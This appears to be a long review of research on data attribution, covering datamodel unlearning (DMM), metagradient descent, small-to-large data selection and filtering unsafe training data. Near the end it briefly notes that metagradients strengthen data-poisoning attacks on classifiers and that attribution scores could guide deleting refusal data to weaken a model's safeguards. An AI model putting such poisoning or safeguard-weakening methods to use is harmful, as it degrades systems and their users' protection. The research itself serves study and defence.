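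Oracle Matching may also help for a reason unrelated to missing targets. To find out, the researchers studied ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty of λ times the sum of its squared parameters, where gradient descent on the retain set is certain to reach the oracle eventually. In a simulation with 400 parameters and 100 examples, 5 of them to be forgotten, almost all of the necessary change was in directions that the retained examples don't cover. Gradient descent moves in those directions only because of the penalty, and each step at learning rate η multiplies the remaining error by 1 − 2ηλ. Oracle Matching also trains on the forgotten examples, so it moves in those directions directly, and it converged much faster when λ was 4. When λ was 400, the penalty was strong enough for plain gradient descent to converge slightly faster. With small random batches, Oracle Matching converged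 faster in both cases. The researchers proved that with such batches its expected squared error shrinks exponentially with the number of steps t, while the error of gradient descent with a constant learning rate can't shrink faster than 1/t². This is because the oracle fits its own predictions perfectly on every batch but doesn't fit the original labels perfectly, so the batches keep moving gradient descent away from the oracle. The theorem assumes true oracle predictions, which DMM doesn't have.

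### The compute that the 5% leaves out

The comparison with retraining includes only the compute for fine-tuning. Training 20,000 networks on random halves of the data takes about as much compute as 10,000 full trainings. If each request then takes 5% of the compute of a retraining, it saves 95%, so DMM would use less compute overall than retraining only after about 10,500 requests (10,000 ÷ 0.95). With 1,000 networks, it would take about 530 requests.

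Georgiev and colleagues reply that this computation is done once and serves many requests, and that papers on unlearning usually don't count such preparation. But they tested only single requests, each starting from a freshly trained model. They acknowledge that after many updates the model may drift so far that the datamodels need recalibrating, which would take more computation.

CIFAR-10 also has too few training images to reach the break-even point of 10,500 requests. At ten images per request, 5,000 requests would delete all 50,000 images. With the datamodels that take less compute, the break-even point is 530 requests, which would delete 5,300 images, several times more than the largest forget set in the tests. A developer who can wait could also collect requests and retrain once for all of them.

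Georgiev's team estimated that TRAK needs a thousandth of the compute that regression does, or about 10 full trainings, which would lower the break-even point to about 11 requests. They used 300 saved models, though, so the estimate makes sense only if many of these came from the same training run. With 300 separate full trainings, the break-even point would be about 320 requests. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues say DMM unlearns well, but they too question whether it can scale once all the compute is counted.

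### What may remain in the weights

The definition of approximate unlearning covers everything about a model, including its parameters, but KLoM measures only outputs, which are also what DMM trains the model to match. The good scores on validation images, which weren't used in fine-tuning, show that the imitation extends to new inputs, but the parameters may still contain information about the data that was meant to be forgotten.

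Georgiev and colleagues also ran U-LiRA in three settings, with random forget sets of 50 or 200 images. U-LiRA tests whether an adversary can recognise a forgotten image, so it relates more closely to privacy than KLoM does, and it doesn't use KLoM's histograms. However, like KLoM, it works from margins, so it can't detect traces that don't affect them.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) looked for such traces in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained a small language model on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and a second model, the oracle, on the English alone. They then fine-tuned the first model until its outputs were almost identical to the oracle's on both languages, and finally trained both models on Korean. The first model learned Korean much faster than the oracle. A third model, which started from random weights and learned to match the same oracle, was about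 as slow as the oracle. The difference must therefore have come from what remained in the first model's weights. The team found the same pattern with multiplication and division.

This is a serious problem for DMM, because the matched model learned from true oracle outputs and DMM has only predictions of them. The settings differ, since Korean was half of the training text and an entire skill, while DMM's forget sets were at most 2% of the training images. Nobody seems to have run the relearning test on a DMM model. Still, Georgiev and colleagues think Oracle Matching is fast because a suitable model exists close to the original one, and a model that has changed so little could easily keep traces of what it learned. Lee and colleagues propose damaging the weights with random noise before matching. At its strongest setting, this resisted relearning as well as full retraining did, but it took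 60 to 80% as much compute as retraining.

Someone who has a copy of the original model may be able to detect unlearning from outputs alone. *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* (2025) reports that models produced by several unlearning methods stay much closer to the original model's outputs around the forget set than independently trained models do. DMM seems likely to have this weakness because its targets are the original model's outputs minus a correction, so they keep that model's random quirks. KLoM wouldn't reveal this, because it compares one group of 100 models with another and never an unlearned model with the model it came from.

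### Attribution and unlearning in language models

Georgiev's team tested only classifiers with few classes. A language model scores tens of thousands of possible tokens at every step, and extending DMM directly would require datamodels for all of those scores. The team say that this would take too much compute without further techniques, and that even the most efficient attribution methods use at least about as much compute as training the original model.

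Measuring how well unlearning worked is also difficult, since KLoM requires many retrained oracles. Lu, Niu and colleagues (2026) warn in *WaterDrum* that existing measures based on a language model's performance can fail when retraining is impractical or when the forget and retain sets have similar content. They propose hiding statistical watermarks in the training text and checking whether the watermarks still appear in the model's output.

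Later work still connects attribution with unlearning but no longer uses datamodels. *GUDA* (2026) reverses the direction, using unlearning to estimate how a group of training images affects an image generator. For language models, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) found the same missing targets problem in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning*. When they retrained a model without the forget set, the probabilities it assigned to the forgotten answers varied widely, so no single target for the loss would have been right. They judged that most existing attribution methods, including datamodels, required too much computation to use during unlearning.

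Their method, DareU, trains a small classifier to predict which data owner's text a response came from. It then uses reinforcement learning to steer the model away from responses that the classifier attributes to an owner who wants their data removed. The target score is zero for every example, so the method doesn't require predicting an oracle's loss.

The results depended on the task. On questions about fictional authors, the overlap between a 7-billion-parameter model's responses and the forgotten answers fell from 0.91 to 0.41, close to the 0.38 of a retrained model. The overlap on retained answers also fell, from 0.90 to 0.80, compared with 0.92 after retraining. On abstracts of scientific papers, the overlap with the forgotten text fell only to 0.46, compared with 0.17 after retraining. Unlearning took 39% of the time needed to repeat the fine-tuning without the forget set on the first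 task and 20% on the second, and neither run involved pretraining.

DareU's classifier identifies whose text a response resembles, but it doesn't estimate how training on that text changed the model. DsDm's experiments showed that resemblance and training effect can differ greatly. A model that never trained on one owner's abstracts might still write something similar after training on other papers in the same field, and DareU would penalise it for that. Lu and colleagues accept that the classifier is imperfect and expect a better attribution method to improve the results.

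## 2025 and 2026: small models choosing for large ones, and gradients through training

DsDm used proxy models with 125 million parameters to choose data for models up to ten times larger, and it ranked each chunk of text once, with a linear estimate. Proxies work only if small and large models benefit from the same data. Ranking each chunk once doesn't account for how an example's value depends on the rest of the training set. Mądry and his co-authors worked on both problems in 2025.

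### Whether small models predict large ones

In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Alaa Khaddaj, Logan Engstrom and Mądry trained language models of several sizes, from 40M to 760M parameters, on each of ten datasets. Six datasets came from single sources, such as Wikipedia or books. The other four were chosen using the selection methods DsDm, DSIR and Classifier, and included the text that DsDm rated worst. Every model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. They measured each model's loss on six test sets, then calculated how closely the small models' losses tracked the large models' losses across the ten datasets.

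Results from models with 57M parameters generally correlated closely with those from the 760M models, although the smaller models trained with 175 times less compute. (An appendix describes the small model as having 80M parameters and using 85 times less compute.) For models with 40M parameters, which used 370 times less compute, the correlation was still strong on four test sets but weaker on SQuAD and TriviaQA.

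Small models were useful even for tasks they couldn't do. On HellaSwag and COPA (a test of cause and effect), some did no better than random guessing, but their losses still followed those of the large models. A model's loss can improve before it gets more answers right.

DsDm's proxy models were a tenth the size of its 1.3B model, a smaller gap than the 13-fold one between the 57M and 760M models. The proxies trained on far more text than is usual for their size, so each used about a third as much compute as the 1.3B model, by the DsDm paper's rule of thumb.

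However, books and Wikipedia differ much more than two chunks of the same web crawl do, so agreement about whole datasets is an easy test. In a second experiment, closer to DsDm's actual use, Khaddaj's team ran DsDm with proxies of 125M to 760M parameters to choose training data for a 760M model, with SQuAD and LAMBADA as targets. Every proxy gave much better results than random selection, but the benefit began to shrink once the proxy's compute fell to about a quarter of the large model's.

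The same paper gives a fuller count of the compute that selection takes. By its formula, scoring 80 million examples with one 125M proxy takes about 4.3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, six times as much as training the 760M model once. More than two thirds of this goes into shrinking the gradients by random projection, a step that DsDm's count of passes left out. By the same formula, DsDm's selection would take about 4.5 × 10²¹ FLOPs instead of 9.2 × 10²⁰. If so, the break-even model size rises from 2.8 billion parameters to about 6 billion.

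### Following the gradient back through training

TRAK takes its gradients from finished models and uses a tangent approximation to estimate what training on other data would have done. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, differentiated through the training run itself. (Engstrom, Andrew Ilyas and Benjamin Chen contributed equally, and the other authors are Axel Feldmann, William Moses and Mądry.)

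A metagradient is the gradient of a trained model's performance with respect to a choice made before training. Let z be a list of numbers describing that choice, such as the weight of each training example. Let A(z) be the trained model and φ a measure of its performance, such as its loss on a target task. The metagradient is then the gradient of φ(A(z)) with respect to z. If z holds the example weights and φ is the target loss, entry i is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight of example i increases.

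Training is a chain of steps. Let sₜ be the state after step t, which consists of the model's parameters and the optimizer's running averages, and write sₜ₊₁ = hₜ(sₜ, z). By the chain rule, the metagradient is

Σ (∂φ/∂sₜ) · (∂hₜ₋₁/∂z), over all steps t from 1 to T

The first factor measures how the final performance depends on the state after step t. It can be computed from the same factor for step t + 1, so the calculation starts at the end of training and moves backwards. It needs the state from every step, but storing thousands of states takes too much space when the model is large.

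The team's algorithm, REPLAY, saves a few states and recreates the others by rerunning parts of the training. Each rerun must repeat the original training exactly, with the same examples in the same order and the same random numbers. Suppose training takes 1,000 steps and REPLAY divides each stretch into k = 10 parts.

1. Train the model, saving the state at steps 0, 100, 200 and so on up to 900.
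2. Go back to step 900 and rerun the last hundred steps, saving every tenth state.
3. Go back to step 990 and rerun the last ten steps, saving every state.
4. Differentiate backwards through those ten steps, delete their states, and do the same from step 980. Continue in this way to the start of training.

The number of stored states is at most about k × logₖ T = 10 × 3 = 30, instead of 1,000, and the computation takes about 1 + logₖ T = 4 training runs. In practice it takes longer, because differentiating through a gradient step requires two to three times as many operations as an ordinary backward pass and can't yet use some of the specialised software that makes ordinary training fast.

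### Making training smoother

Engstrom and colleagues computed metagradients exactly, but with ordinary training setups they often got infinite values or directions that didn't help. A gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes, so if performance varies erratically when the data changes slightly, the gradient is a poor guide to any change large enough to matter.

They therefore devised metasmoothness, a measure of how smoothly a training setup responds. They train one model on the original data, another on data shifted slightly in a random direction (by altering pixels, for example), and a third on data shifted twice as far. For each parameter, they check whether the second shift moved its value in the same direction as the first. Agreement counts as +1 and disagreement as −1. The score is the average over all parameters, weighted by how far each moved between the first model and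 the third.

On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-9 scored higher for smoothness when the researchers made it wider, scaled down its final output, and normalised the values in each layer before the activation function instead of after it. The smoothest setups were nearly as accurate as the best ones, and metagradients were much more effective at changing their performance than that of less smooth ones.

### Adding and removing examples

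To select data, the team gives each example a count: 0 leaves it out, 1 includes it once and 2 includes it twice. Counts are whole numbers and have no gradient, so the team also gives each example an extra weight zᵢ that applies at only one step, late in training. These weights are all 0, so they don't affect training, but the metagradient still shows how the target loss would change if each weight increased slightly. Metagradient descent then repeats three steps.

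1. Train a model with the current counts.
2. Compute the metagradient g of the target loss with respect to the extra weights.
3. Pick a random share of the examples. Add 1 to the count of each one whose gᵢ is negative, since more of it should lower the loss. Subtract 1 where gᵢ is positive, but never go below 0.

Repeating these steps helps with duplicates. If two copies of a useful text enter the selection together, the next model learns from both, and its metagradient may lead the method to remove one. Within each round, though, the method still assumes that the effects of examples add up. The metagradient measures the effect of seeing an example once near the end of training (at step 2,800 of 3,125 in one experiment), which may differ from the effect of including it throughout.

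The first test was DataComp-small, a competition in choosing data for CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. The organisers fix the training procedure and provide links to 12.8 million image-caption pairs, about 80% of which still worked. The score is an average over 38 benchmarks. Metagradient descent beat the previous best entry by about as much as that entry had beaten random data. But for 27 of the 38 benchmarks, the target samples came from the benchmark's own training data. They didn't overlap with the test samples, but the result applies best to a developer who knows the tasks in advance.

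The second test was instruction tuning, in which developers fine-tune a language model on examples of instructions and good responses. The main competing method was LESS (low-rank gradient similarity search), which Mengzhou Xia and colleagues introduced in 2024. LESS shrinks gradients by random projection, as TRAK does, and keeps the training examples whose gradients are most similar in direction to those of the target samples. Engstrom and colleagues fine-tuned Google's Gemma-2B on examples selected from a pool of about 270,000 and tested it on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, and MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

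| Training data | BBH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| All examples | 35.2% | 41.2% |
| Selected by LESS | 35.2% | 41.8% |
| Selected by metagradient descent | 36.7% | 42.5% |

The BBH test had 920 questions, so the 1.5-point lead is about 14 questions and could be partly luck. The lead on MMLU is smaller, but that test had almost 19,000 questions.

The team also saw signs of overfitting. The method adjusts 270,679 counts to suit only 23 target samples for BBH or 57 for MMLU. Over the rounds, the gap between the loss on those samples and the loss on separate validation samples widened. The team used the validation samples to help choose which round's selection to keep.

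Neither experiment included DsDm or limited the compute used in selection. Every round requires retraining the model, and the rounds can't run in parallel. Engstrom and colleagues suggest using small proxies to reduce the compute, but this approach would again depend on small models predicting large ones.

Robotics researchers have adopted the method. *DataMIL* (2025) uses metagradient descent to select training data for robots that learn by imitation, and *GUILD* (2026) uses REPLAY to estimate how each demonstration affects a robot's performance. Metagradient descent also makes data poisoning more effective. An attacker who uses it to alter 2.5% of the training images can cut a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 92% to 78%.

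### Whether useful data changes during training

DsDm's ranking also doesn't depend on when the model sees an example. In *MATES*, Yu, Das and Xiong (2024) argued that the most useful data changes during training. Every 10,000 steps, they trained the current model for one step on each text in a sample and recorded how much its loss on LAMBADA fell. They then trained a small language model to predict these reductions, used it to score the whole pool, and drew a fifth of the pool for the next stage, favouring texts with high scores.

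The scores changed a lot during training. Among 80,000 random texts, a Wikipedia passage about college football ranked second after 20,000 steps and about 23,000th after 30,000. When Yu and colleagues trained their scoring models only once, the scores had correlations below 0.5 with the measured effects. Updating the models regularly raised the correlation to about 0.7.

They also compared selection methods by training 1B-parameter models on 25 billion tokens from C4. The table gives average accuracy on nine benchmarks and the total compute, including selection.

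| Method | Accuracy | Compute (10¹⁹ FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.4% | 17.7 |
| DSIR | 46.3% | 17.7 |
| DsDm | 46.7% | 22.0 |
| SemDeDup | 47.1% | 19.1 |
| MATES | 47.5% | 20.0 |

DsDm's gain of 0.3 points over random data is small enough to be due to chance. But Yu and colleagues tested a limited version of DsDm. They used only LAMBADA as the target, whereas DsDm's best results came from three target tasks. They also used about a twentieth of the original method's selection compute, even by the lower estimate.

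The changing ranks are weaker evidence against datamodels than they may seem, because MATES measures how one more training step on a text changes the current model, while a datamodel predicts how including the text at all affects the final model. The first effect can change during training without any change in the second. Like linear datamodels, MATES adds up separate effects, which the MATES paper lists as a limitation. *LLM Data Selection and Utilization via Dynamic Bi-level Optimization* (2025) continues the work on how the usefulness of data changes during training by dividing training into five stages and relearning which data helps.

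### When selection has to pay for itself

Yin and Rush based their tenfold ratio for gradient-based selection on more than 600 fine-tuned models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For a fixed amount of training, LESS consistently gave the best results. Once they counted the compute for selection, keyword search and a small text-comparison model did better for 7B and 13B models. LESS overtook them only when a 7B model selected data for a 70B model. With 7B models, LESS had to share the same gradients across 20 target tasks to outperform them. *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026) likewise recommends compute-heavy selection only when the training that follows is large enough to justify it.

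Extra training can't always replace selection, however. *GradAlign* (2026) uses gradients to choose problems for reinforcement learning. In one test with a noisy collection of problems, this took more compute per step than random selection but gave a better final model. The model trained on randomly selected problems began to get worse after 120 steps, so training it for longer wouldn't have closed the gap.

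In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested attribution methods, including LESS and MATES, on selecting training data, finding toxic examples and tracing facts to their source. No method was best at everything, and in some applications simpler methods, such as language models used as classifiers, matched or outperformed the attribution methods. The benchmark leaves out DsDm and metagradient descent, and its pretraining test trains a saved model for only 200 more steps.

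### Finding unsafe training data

In *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025) used attribution to find training examples that make a model less safe. They hid either 97 or 65 harmful responses among about 41,600 ordinary conversations. They then ranked the training examples by how closely their gradients matched those of known unsafe examples, much as LESS does, and removed the highest-ranked ones. The method detected the harmful responses better than existing moderation tools, and models retrained on the filtered data were safer. But the safety tests used only 20 or 30 harmful requests, so one changed answer moves the result by 3 to 5 percentage points.

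Tracing a model's harmful answers back to unsafe training examples often worked poorly, because most of the words in a long answer are harmless. Pan and colleagues instead used a moderation classifier and human checks to find a few unsafe examples, then used attribution to look for the rest. Their method outperformed this kind of classifier but still depends partly on one.

Examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests can look very similar to harmful examples. Jiao and colleagues found that attribution methods did much worse at detecting unsafe examples when the training data also contained such refusals. A developer who filtered by attribution scores could therefore remove the data that makes a model safer. Neither group tested DsDm or metagradient descent, or tried to choose pretraining text that encourages good behaviour.

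*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traces a model's refusals to pairs of prompts and responses in its fine-tuning data. The scores are meant to help find faulty pairs and gaps in what the model refuses, but the paper warns that an attacker could also use them to choose which pairs to delete to weaken the model's safeguards.
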